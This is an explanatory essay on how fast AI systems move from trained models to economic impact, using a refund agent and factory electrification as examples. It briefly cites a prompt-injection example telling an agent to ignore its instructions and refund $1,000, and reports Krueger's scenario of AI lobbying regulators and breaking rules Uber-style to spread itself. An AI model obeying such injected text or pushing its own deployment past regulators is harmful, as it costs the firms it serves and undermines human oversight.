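# How quickly AI systems are deployed, and what delays them

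## What lies between a trained model and its economic effect

Deployment lag is the time between an AI system first succeeding at a task in tests and AI doing a large share of that task in the economy. It matters most to people who forecast transformative impact, meaning change on the scale of the industrial revolution. They often define such change by a large rise in economic growth. Two forecasters who agree on what AI systems will be able to do in 2030 can still disagree by decades about when growth will rise.

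The lag begins with a trained model, a program that a developer has fitted to huge amounts of data, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT. A language model on its own only produces text. To carry out a task in a business, it has to become part of an agent, a system in which the model chooses the next step and acts through other software. For example, an agent could handle customer refunds, an ordinary task where a mistake costs somebody money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a manual for product and engineering teams, lists refund approval among the jobs that fixed rules handle poorly, because much of it depends on exceptions and judgement.

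Once the model is trained, four steps remain before such agents handle most refunds. Reliability work is the testing, fixing, monitoring and redesign that make a capable system fit for use. Release makes the system available to customers. Integration connects it to an organisation's data, software, rules and ways of working. Diffusion is the system's spread across people, firms and countries, and their increasing use of it.

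### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do under test conditions, usually reported as an average success rate. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on customer service. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow a written company policy and make changes in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. Another common measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%.

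Reliability is how consistently a system works across repeated runs, changed conditions and unusual cases, and how bad its failures are. GPT-4o's score on retail tasks fell below 25% when Yao and colleagues counted a task as passed only if the model succeeded in all eight attempts. That result is two years old and is weak evidence about current models, but it shows why reliability should be measured separately from success on a single attempt.

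Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent with 90% average success may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 refund requests arrive, and an employee needs six minutes to settle one from scratch or one minute to check an agent's draft decision. Staff would spend 1,000 minutes checking the drafts and 600 redoing the 100 bad ones, a total of 1,600 minutes instead of 6,000, provided they catch the errors. Without these checks, 100 wrong decisions would go straight to customers or into the accounts. Rabanser and colleagues explain the wide use of AI coding assistants in the same way, since a programmer reviews their output before it takes effect.

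The average also doesn't show which requests fail. Suppose two agents each get 90% of requests right. One fails on every order paid for with two cards and on nothing else, so a retailer can send those orders to staff and let the agent handle the rest unattended. The other fails on a random tenth of requests, so the retailer can't tell in advance which ones to send to staff.

How accurate an unattended agent must be depends on how much its errors cost. If removing the human check saves *s* dollars of labour per request but adds errors at a rate *e*, and each error costs *c* dollars on average, removing it saves money overall only when *s* > *e* × *c*. For example, if removing the check saves $4 per request and adds an error to 10% of requests, the average error must cost less than $40.

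An error can cost the company much more. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim over a chatbot's wrong advice on refunds. Jake Moffatt, booking flights after a grandmother's death, read in the chatbot's answer that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. If every error cost that much, and skipping the check saved four Canadian dollars per request, the error rate would have to stay below about 0.5% for the company to save money.

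### The four steps for a refund agent

The developer trains and tests the model for reliability, and whoever builds the agent, whether a software vendor or the retailer itself, has to test the whole system. The OpenAI guide advises builders to turn existing policy documents into explicit instructions, with branches for cases such as a customer leaving out a needed detail. Builders also add guardrails, which are automatic checks on what goes into the agent and what it may do. The guide's example of an attack is a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The guide also recommends that a person oversee large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows".

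This work stalls when a model keeps making errors that nobody can fix or predict. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on a corrected part of τ-bench. Wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common rule violation, even though the newest models broke far fewer rules overall.

The developer controls the model's release. Release lag is the time from when a developer has a trained model to when customers can use it. A developer may choose a staged release, giving the model first to a limited group or withholding some functions. Often the developer is already using the model inside the company, which is called internal deployment. Worrying safety test results or a shortage of computing power to serve customers can delay a release.

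A retailer that buys its refund agent also has to wait for the vendor to release it. Amazon's cloud-computing arm launched such agents around the start of December 2026, according to the payments news outlet PYMNTS in *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

Integration is up to the retailer. The agent needs access to order records and payment systems, some of which are too old to have an interface that other programs can use. OpenAI suggests having the agent operate the old software through its screens, as an employee would. Connecting the systems can save time. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code and now type a prompt, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

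Missing knowledge can stall integration as easily as old software can. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten. A company's real refund policy, for example, may depend partly on what experienced staff approve. Problems can also arise when an AI agent hands a case to staff. PYMNTS's *Best Buy Uses AI to Stop Passing Customers Around* reports that 96% of contact-centre leaders believe case details survive this handoff, while 83% of consumers say they still have to repeat themselves. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, worked on this problem and raised the share of calls it resolves without a human by more than 50%. This is a relative increase, so it doesn't show how large the share is.

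No single group controls how AI spreads. Each retailer decides for itself, customers can resist, and legislators can set rules. Modern Retail's *Customer-service phone lines are getting a second look thanks to AI fatigue* cites a SurveyMonkey study in which 79% of Americans strongly preferred a human to an AI agent, and describes brands that have opened staffed phone lines to set themselves apart. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, California businesses must try to connect a customer who is stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back. Retailers covered by that rule will need human staff however good their AI agents become.

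The steps overlap. Reliability work continues long after release because customers raise cases that testers didn't anticipate, and a retailer may integrate an agent for order tracking while still testing it on refunds. A new model can also force a firm to repeat earlier steps, since instructions and guardrails that suited the old model may not suit its replacement. A higher average score doesn't guarantee that the replacement will behave more consistently. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often behaved at least as consistently as larger ones. The firm usually doesn't have to repeat everything, because its database connections, written policies and record of past failures carry over. With these in place, it can test the replacement sooner than it tested the original.

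### Invention, innovation and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the same period differently, using terms from the study of how technologies spread. They define invention as the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that improve what AI can do. Innovation is the development of products and applications that consumers and businesses can use. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises. Narayanan and Kapoor expect each stage to have its own limits on speed, so they conclude that large economic effects will take decades.

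A review in the online law journal Jotwell illustrates the scheme with legal work. Creating the next version of a language model is invention, building a better legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor further divide diffusion into individuals learning to use a tool and changes in organisations and laws. The latter often require many parties to act together and are much harder to predict. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slide presentation of the argument, pairs each stage with the evidence that measures it. The refund agent fits his scheme as follows.

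| Stage | The refund agent | What measures it |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | A language model able to follow a refund policy | Benchmarks |
| Innovation | A refund agent that retailers can buy | Uplift studies, which compare work done with and without the tool |
| Diffusion: early adoption | Some retailers switch it on and their staff learn its habits | Surveys |
| Diffusion: adaptation | Retailers reorganise customer service around it, and the law adjusts | Economic indicators |

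Reliability work and release belong mostly to innovation in this scheme. Integration is partly innovation and partly diffusion, since a retailer that connects an agent to its systems is both finishing a product and adopting one. Developers are blurring the boundary too. Narayanan and Kapoor note that OpenAI now has engineers who help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit its models into their operations.

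### Three questions with different answers

People who ask when AI will "handle refunds" may be asking when AI will be able to do the task, when a product that does it will be on sale, or when AI will do most of the work. These dates can be years apart, and evidence for one does not establish another.

Whether AI can handle refunds depends on how reliable it has to be. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded a bit less than half the time on τ-bench, and it succeeded eight times in a row much less often. The availability of products is easier to date. Amazon was selling refund agents by December 2026, and other companies' chatbots were already starting returns before then. The share of refunds that AI settles without a person is the hardest to establish. Modern Retail reports that nearly every major retailer uses customer-service chatbots "in at least some capacity", which could mean that AI settles most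 refunds or hardly any.

Confusing a product's availability with its use is especially common. Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment means only that a capability is available in a product. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after these models came out, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

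The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, similarly thinks forecasts go wrong when people jump from one time scale to another. He estimates that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes twenty years or more to scale up, and that technologies that reshape the economy need more than fifty years of use at scale to do so. Hype has its own time scale, rising quickly and dying down as new hype comes along. His intervals are rules of thumb from a handful of cases, such as the Linux operating system, and people dispute whether AI will follow them.

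### Speed and smoothness

A deployment can be fast without being smooth. In a smooth deployment, customers have steady access, developers and firms seldom withdraw what they have launched, and few serious failures occur in use. Several well-known launches had serious failures. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers had evidently not expected people to have. A tool from the health-software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the error to the tool's training data, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

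Speed and smoothness conflict in deployment because some failures show up only in use, and heavier use reveals them sooner. Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a week and its agent makes one kind of serious mistake once in 10,000 requests. If the agent handles every request from the first day, the mistake will appear about once a week. If it starts with 5% of requests, the mistake will take about 20 weeks on average to appear. The slower start harms fewer customers during that time, but the retailer also learns more slowly and may expand the agent's role before the mistake has ever appeared.

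Rushing deployment can also delay it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast two self-driving car companies, Waymo, which has a reputation for conservative deployment, and Cruise, which expanded more aggressively and had worse safety outcomes. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. They believe the poor safety record caused much of the commercial failure, though they are generalising from four companies.

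## Arguments that deployment will be slow or fast

Most people who debate how quickly AI will be deployed accept that integration, regulation and habit slow deployment today. They disagree about whether these will also slow the deployment of much more capable systems.

### The speed-limit argument

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that deployment will be slow. They say that better models do not remove the limits on how fast people can build products and reorganise work around them, so even a sudden jump in capability would change the economy gradually. They attribute these limits to safety in high-stakes uses, the need to learn from real use, the pace at which organisations change, and law and social norms.

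Safety concerns slow deployment because testers can't anticipate every situation a complex model will encounter, and people want evidence before they rely on a system whose errors could ruin someone's life. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on an earlier survey of about 50 machine learning applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these applications use decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. The survey found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

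Narayanan and Kapoor's example of a failure is Epic's sepsis predictor, which missed most cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It had learned from antibiotic prescriptions, a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis. They think this kind of error is hard to catch when a complex model can use any variable in the records.

The sepsis tool is odd evidence that deployment is slow, however, because hospitals were using it before anyone caught the mistake, though the case does give them a reason to adopt the next tool more slowly. AI could also speed up the checking. A good automated auditor might have found the fault by comparing when staff record each input with when the tool must give its warning. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect auditing methods to improve, so checking may delay deployment less as AI gets better.

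The need to learn from real use is harder to avoid. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because safety limited how much larger each round of road testing could be than the last. Refund agents fall between the two. A wrong refund does much less harm than a crash, but no retailer will let an agent make a million wrong refunds in order to learn. Because so much of what a firm knows is unwritten, each industry, and sometimes each firm, may have to learn this way separately, and privacy rules can stop firms from pooling the results. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the strictest limits where AI has to add to human knowledge through experiments on people, as in drug testing or economic policy.

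Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a newsletter review of their essay, gives one possible reply. Developers can train some skills in the lab, especially programming, and a system that becomes superb at programming may pick up general skills that let it learn other jobs with little feedback. The review leaves open the empirical question of whether skills carry over like this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that better models remove the work of building products. A social media site's recommendation system has a learned model at its core, but programmers wrote the code around it, which can run to about a million lines. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a blog post written in reply, counters that AI now writes much of this code. According to the post, engineers at some companies write very little by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has produced about 90% of its own code.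 This is a good reply about the work of writing code, but people still have to decide what the code should do. A retailer, for example, has to decide which refunds its code should approve.

Organisations change slowly because people have to alter their routines before they benefit much from a tool. Factory owners took decades to gain from electricity for this reason. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20% within three. But personal computers were expensive, and many people who have tried generative AI seldom use it.

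*AI is Not Normal Technology* compares AI with smartphones, search and social media, which took off within years, rather than with personal computers. That comparison fits one person using a chatbot better than it fits a returns department, because people could start using a smartphone without reorganising a workplace or asking a compliance officer. The post concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor "might be completely right about diffusion", and mainly objects to their calling AI normal.

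A better reply is that earlier technologies could not adapt themselves to the job. Factory owners, for example, had to redesign their buildings around electric motors. Second Thoughts suggests that AI might do the adapting itself as its capabilities grow. An agent that operates a retailer's old software through its on-screen interface already does a little of this.

Law is the remaining limit. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU AI Act puts strict requirements on high-risk uses. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies "can and must" regulate new high-stakes uses as they appear. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new trading curbs, such as circuit breakers, after the technology had already spread. Second Thoughts points out that their argument therefore depends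 partly on what people choose to do. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that no fast route leads to AI general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and they assume that people will resist the temptation to remove human supervision. If governments and firms remove it, some of the limits on speed disappear even without such general AI.

### The incentive to wait

Rapid progress can also delay deployment. If a firm expects a much better model soon that will make today's integration work worthless, it may save money by waiting.

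A firm that will integrate a better model in *T* months anyway saves money by integrating today's model now only if *b* × *T* > *K* − *r*, where *b* is the monthly saving from today's model, *K* is the cost of integrating it, and *r* is the dollar value of the integration work that will carry over to the replacement. For example, a refund agent might cost $120,000 to integrate and save $10,000 a month. If the replacement is 18 months away, the firm saves $180,000 in the meantime and should integrate now. If the replacement is six months away, the firm saves only $60,000 and should wait, unless more than half of the work carries over.

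Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who was launching an investment firm, was pessimistic about "wrapper" companies, which build products on top of other firms' models, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*, 2024). He thought they were "betting on stagnation", since far better models would arrive and make their painstaking integration work irrelevant.

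The argument for waiting depends on *r* being small, but for many firms it isn't, because much of the work can be reused when the model changes. A firm that waits also gives up what it would have learned about its own operations. And if a new model comes out every six months, a firm that follows the rule with a small *r* will wait every time and never adopt anything. Waiting makes sense mainly for a firm that expects a particular future model to be far cheaper to integrate than today's.

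Developers can have a similar reason to delay deployment. Tom Davidson, who studied the speed of AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, writes in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) that a developer whose AI can speed up its own research may prefer to use the AI for that instead of selling it. Once the research stops yielding fast gains, the developer's incentive is to sell, and a very capable system could reach the whole economy at once. Davidson adds that even such a developer would probably sell the easiest applications to raise money and attract investors, and that other developers could specialise in the customers it neglected.

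### Cheap copies and competition

The simplest argument for fast deployment is that software costs almost nothing to copy. A car maker has to build every car it sells, but once a vendor has a working AI agent that handles refunds, it can supply each new customer the same day. If earlier technologies spread slowly because they were hard to distribute, AI should spread much faster.

But besides the copy, a firm pays to have the system customised for its business. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* examines this cost for computer vision, the use of AI to interpret images. Automating 80% of vision tasks is technically feasible, but once customisation is included, automation is both feasible and worth the money for only 23% of worker tasks, measured by pay. Big firms can spread the cost over more employees. If customisation costs $200,000 and saves $10,000 a year per employee, a retailer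 with 100 employees handling refunds recovers the money in about ten weeks, while a shop with one such employee needs 20 years.

Brookings expects AI to spread further as deployment gets cheaper and each deployment covers more work. How far its estimate applies to language models depends on how much customisation they need. They need very little for some tasks, and Narayanan and Kapoor grant that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation app. An agent that pays out a retailer's money needs much more customisation.

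Competition is another reason to expect fast deployment. If firms that adopt AI early can charge less or work faster, they will take customers from firms that hesitate, which must then adopt AI too or shrink. Deployment would still be fast even if most managers were cautious, because only a few have to go first. Second Thoughts suggests the first adopters could be nimble startups, countries with little regulation, or companies willing to ignore rules, as Uber ignored taxi laws.

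Competition speeds up deployment only if early adoption is an advantage. Cruise moved faster than Waymo and lost its licence. A retailer that removes human checks too soon loses money on the errors, and its slower rivals can learn from them. Even successful challengers need time to grow. One that starts with 1% of a market and doubles its share every year has 32% after five years. That is fast compared with electrification, but widespread use still comes years after a working product. Competition is also weaker where entrants need a licence, as in medicine, or where customers rarely switch.

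### AI that deploys itself

David Scott Krueger, an AI researcher and founder of the nonprofit Evitable, argues in his post *The real AI deploys itself* that AI at least as good as top human experts could take over the work of installing, selling and defending AI, which the arguments so far assume people must do. Skilled people can already reduce all the usual frictions, he says, but there aren't enough of them. Such AI would provide this skilled labour in abundance, and its owners would profit from using it to spread the AI further. He concludes that it would overcome the frictions that slow today's systems.

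By "real AI" Krueger means systems with that level of ability, and he accepts that frictions will matter for AI "for the foreseeable future". He then takes the frictions in turn:

- Learning from the real world would go faster because top human scientists already learn a lot from few experiments, by thinking hard about which hypotheses are worth testing, and real AI would be at least as good at this.
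- Integration would resemble hiring. The AI could shadow existing workers and talk to them about their jobs, and its developer could offer a free month's trial.
- Managers who distrusted AI would meet an excellent salesperson, or a human one with AI assistance, and would see their competitors adopting it.
- Regulation would face AI lobbyists. Krueger expects AI companies to copy Uber, which broke laws to grow quickly and had loyal customers by the time its opponents organised.

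Copies of the system could also work in parallel and share what each had learned, so the hundredth integration would benefit from the first 99. A company's plans or ordinary market forces would be enough to bring this about, even if AI remained under human control.

A reader replied under Krueger's post that companies will deploy weaker AI before "real AI" arrives. The reader imagined today's AI with another year of progress and the same uneven strengths and weaknesses. Integrating it would take a lot of work, but its speed and low cost would make that worthwhile for large companies and new ones. Only small, old businesses such as window-tinting shops would mostly do without it. Firms would already have connected their systems and changed their routines by the time "real AI" arrived, so deployment would happen in many smaller steps, with people doing much of the work on the early ones.

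Krueger's argument may also be circular. It requires AI to be an expert in sales, office politics and many trades before it spreads. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that AI can learn much practical knowledge only from wide use. If that is true of these skills, AI will not be able to deploy itself until people have already deployed it widely. Krueger would have to answer that AI can learn enough from a few customers, as a good consultant does.

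How persuasive AI is also affects how quickly it is deployed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists this among the predictions that have already proved false or soon will. But persuasive AI won't necessarily overcome opposition, because unions, rival firms and regulators can use AI too. Krueger concedes that people can use labour to add friction as well as remove it, for example when a nonprofit shows that a company is breaking the rules. He thinks the people adding friction will start too late, because AI companies get to use their technology first.

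### The "sonic boom"

An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns its own noise, so people on the ground hear nothing and then a single loud clap. Some forecasters expect AI's economic effects to arrive in the same way. The argument goes like this:

1. AI that can do only part of a job is hard to use, because a firm has to reorganise the job around it.
2. AI that can do nearly the whole job is easy to use, because it can take a worker's place with little reorganisation.
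3. The time between the two kinds of AI will be shorter than the time firms need to reorganise.
4. Firms will therefore adopt little until the near-complete substitute arrives, and then adopt a great deal at once.

Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* referred to "the 'sonic boom' argument for fast takeoff" before the essay that made the argument widely known. Takeoff here means the rapid improvement of AI as it approaches and passes human level. Davidson described the argument as closely related to his own point about partial automation. Restructuring a business for partial automation typically takes decades, because the tasks within a job depend on one another in messy ways and firms have arranged everything for one person who knows the whole context. If full automation followed within a few years, firms would not have time for this restructuring.

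Davidson's conclusion was milder than that of the sonic boom argument. He still expected partial automation to come first, because AI that does part of a job with little restructuring would remain somewhat easier to build than AI that does all of it. The lack of time to restructure would narrow the gap between the two but not close it.

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) popularised the argument that companies could deploy AI quickly once it can work like a remote employee. Aschenbrenner thought the models of the time had more ability than they could use, because they lacked things like long-term memory and the ability to operate a computer. Removing these obstacles, which he called "unhobbling", would produce a "drop-in remote worker". A company could introduce it like a new employee, and it would message colleagues, use ordinary office software and finish projects that take weeks.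 Earlier models would need a lot of tedious work, or "schlep", to fit into a business. Aschenbrenner thought it plausible that the schlep would take longer than the unhobbling. Drop-in workers would then arrive before companies had fully integrated the earlier models, so the jump in economic value "could be somewhat discontinuous".

Whether there is a sonic boom depends on whether drop-in AI workers arrive before companies finish reorganising around partial automation. Suppose a retailer needs five years to reorganise customer service around AI agents that handle part of the work. If a drop-in worker arrives after three years, the retailer never finishes, and a manager who expected this would not have started. If it arrives after 20 years, the retailer first gets 15 years of gains from partial automation, and there is no boom. Low adoption today is consistent with both the sonic boom and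 the speed-limit argument, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

Software development is a partial test of this argument, and the results go against its strong version. Aschenbrenner told Patel that intermediate models would have made software engineers more productive, then asked, "But will the software engineer adopt it?" Many engineers did. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes companies where engineers now write little code by hand, and these companies adopted AI while it still needed engineers to direct it. Programming is an unusually favourable case, though, because the tools fit into software that programmers already use, and programmers can test the results before anything goes live. A hospital or a bank would have to reorganise much more to use AI.

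*The first type of transformative AI?*, by the research organisation Forethought, doubts the argument for a more general reason. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, so AI should be good enough to cause a lot of change before it is a complete substitute. Forethought adds that adoption can still be fast and feel sudden once a technology reaches a certain quality.

Steady improvement in AI can lead to sudden or gradual adoption, depending on how much the cost of errors varies between firms. Suppose removing a human check saves $4 per request. Removing it saves money overall if the average error costs less than $40 when 10% of requests go wrong, $400 when 1% do, and $4,000 when 0.1% do. If the error rate halves every year, each tenfold drop takes a little over three years. If most firms' errors cost about the same, those firms will find it worthwhile to remove the check at around the same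 time, and adoption will look sudden. If some errors cost $40 and others $4,000, adoption will be spread over more than six years.

Even an AI that could completely substitute for a human worker would not remove every limit on deployment. Aschenbrenner grants that robotics may take longer, and that regulation or society's choices could easily slow AI's spread in medicine and law. The drop-in worker is a substitute for people who work at a computer, in jobs where the law lets an employer use AI instead of a person. A retailer would also have to trust it with money. An agent that can do every part of the refund job may still make rare, expensive mistakes, and the retailer would need to see it handle many refunds to learn how rare they are.

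### Patel and Amodei on slow diffusion

Patel has since argued that people use slow diffusion to excuse abilities that AI systems lack. In a December 2025 essay on AI progress, he wrote that firms hire people all the time, although a new employee knows little about the business and may turn out to be bad at the job. He argued that an AI system with a person's full range of abilities would be easier to take on, because it could read the company's files in minutes, its copies could share what they learned, and an employer could judge it by the copies already at work. Yet firms spend far less on AI than the tens of trillions of dollars a year they pay knowledge workers. Patel concludes that AI systems still lack abilities that jobs require, such as learning on the job.

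Patel can therefore accept that AI has little economic effect today and still expect rapid change later. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the delay to continue even after AI gains the abilities it now lacks.

Part of this disagreement is about what "capability" means. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson says that AI can "readily" perform a task only if the engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and an organisation that made them a priority could finish them within a year. By this standard, a refund agent that needs three years of restructuring can't yet readily do the job, so Patel would be right that capability is missing. If capability means success under test conditions, the same agent has it and the three years are deployment lag. The remaining disagreement is about whether systems that need little restructuring would also spread slowly.

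Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a middle position when Patel interviewed him in February 2026. He described two fast exponential trends, one in what models can do and a later one in their spread through the economy. He expected AI to spread much faster than any previous technology, but not instantly. He said individual programmers and startups adopt tools like Claude Code many months before large companies do, because large companies have to complete legal, security and compliance reviews and then roll the tools out to staff.

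This is a good reply to Patel. The startup and the large company can buy the same product, so missing capability is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them, although the large company's older and more tangled code may be harder for the tool to handle. It also gives little support to Narayanan and Kapoor, since a delay of months is far shorter than the decades they expect. But Amodei has a commercial interest in persuading customers and investors that AI will spread quickly, and programming tools are among the easiest AI products to adopt.

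### Whether AI removes the frictions

The two sides disagree most about whether capable AI will remove the delays that other technologies faced or be subject to them too. AI can remove a delay by doing the work that causes it, such as connecting a retailer's old payment system or interviewing staff to find out which refunds they actually approve. But deployment still has to wait while patients in a drug trial show whether a treatment worked, or while a legislature debates a new rule.

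Most deployments involve both skilled work and waiting. An 18-month rollout might consist of 12 months of skilled work and six months of waiting for approvals and trial results. If AI did the skilled work ten times faster, the rollout would take 7.2 months, and even if AI did it instantly, the rollout would still take six. To get below six months, AI would have to shorten the waiting too, which is why lobbying and persuasion matter so much to Krueger's argument. Davidson likewise thinks that superhuman AI might get past regulatory barriers by convincing regulators, in good faith, that wider use would cure diseases. But he also expects people to be cautious about handing over decisions, even with strong evidence that AI is safe, and he expects workers whom AI is about to replace to try to block its deployment.

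Comparing successive models at the same firm would test whether AI removes the frictions that delay deployment or is only delayed by them. If it removes them, the time from a model's release to its routine use should fall with each generation, even where the firm's rules and old software stay the same. Otherwise, the wait will stay about as long even as the models improve. The comparison has to account for work carried over from earlier models, which would shorten later rollouts even if AI had done none of it.

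## How long earlier technologies took to spread

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to change the economy, partly because electricity took decades to change factories. The economic historian Paul David made that story famous while trying to explain why American productivity was growing more slowly than before in the late 1980s, even though firms were buying large numbers of computers. Few factory machines ran on electricity in 1900. David (1990) pointed out that about as much time had passed by then since Edison's first lamps and power stations as had passed by 1990 since the first microprocessor.

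### Electric motors in factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually drove all the machines. The engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and belts carried the power down to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room or the whole factory.

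Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but for some years they changed factories very little. Owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. The mill could draw power from a dam upriver, but the power still reached the looms through shafts and belts. The next arrangement was group drive, in which each motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. Under unit drive, each machine had its own motor and the factory no longer needed the shafts.

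Unit drive saved energy and let owners redesign the factory. David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that a building without heavy overhead shafting could be lighter and have a single storey. Owners could arrange machines in the order materials passed through them, so less material travelled back and forth. Managers could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Employers also wanted literate workers who could learn a series of new routines, and tried harder to keep them because electrified production was vulnerable to disruption.

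Around 1900, electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and David estimates that they took roughly two more decades to reach 50%. David and Wright put the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. This faster growth began about 36 years after the first factory motor, when motors already supplied half the power. That half included any motor that turned the old shafts, even if nothing else in the factory had changed.

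Owners waited largely because their old factories still worked. Suppose a steam-powered plant costs $100,000 a year to run, while an electric plant would cost $70,000, plus $40,000 in interest and wear on the new building and machines. The owner has already paid for the steam plant, so replacing it would raise the yearly cost from $100,000 to $110,000. A newcomer has to pay for a plant either way. If interest and wear on a new steam plant would be $35,000 a year, steam would cost the newcomer $135,000 in total, so the newcomer chooses electricity. The owner switches only when cheaper power brings the electric plant's running cost below $60,000. David and Wright report that electrification gained momentum after 1914–17, when the real price of power from utilities fell substantially, and that the 1920s were a good time to invest in new plants.

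Electricity was only one cause of the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to use labour better. Factory-level evidence could help separate these causes, but most of it is missing. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) notes that the effects of electricity were hard to quantify because the manufacturing census's original records were destroyed, so it uses state reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926 instead.

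### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. The technologies come from fields such as transport, telecommunications, steelmaking and electricity.

Comin and Hobijn don't observe the date of adoption directly. They infer it from how a country's use of the technology grew afterwards, measured for example by the number of telephones or the amount of electricity produced. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, give a simple form of the curve:

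log(use) = *a* + *b* × *t* + *c* × log(*t* − *τ* − *D*)

Here *t* is the year, *τ* is the year of invention and *D* is the adoption lag, so the technology arrives in the year *τ* + *D*. The last term climbs steeply just after arrival and then flattens. If a country's use of a technology invented in 1900 is still climbing steeply in 1950, the best fit might put its arrival there in 1940, a lag of 40 years. If the curve has flattened by 1950, the technology probably arrived much earlier. The constant *a* is higher in countries that use the technology more intensively.

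The average lag was 45 years, but it is a poor guide to any single technology. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), found an average of 47 years with a standard deviation of 39 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variance, and differences between countries 18%. Newer technologies arrived faster throughout the two centuries studied, so the acceleration began long before computers.

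Fink and colleagues extended the data to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, in 139 countries. The average lag was 41 years, and it fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. Part of the fall may be an artefact. A technology invented in 2005 can't yet have a lag of 50 years, so the slowest arrivals are missing from the newest group.

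Adding any of these averages to the date of an AI breakthrough would be a mistake. Comin and Hobijn's lag ends when a technology arrives in a country, while deployment lag ends when it does a large share of the work. By their definition, the United States had almost no lag in adopting electric factory motors, because a factory was using one about a year after Edison began selling electric power. But the productivity surge didn't come until the 1920s. Their average also includes many poor countries that received technologies late.

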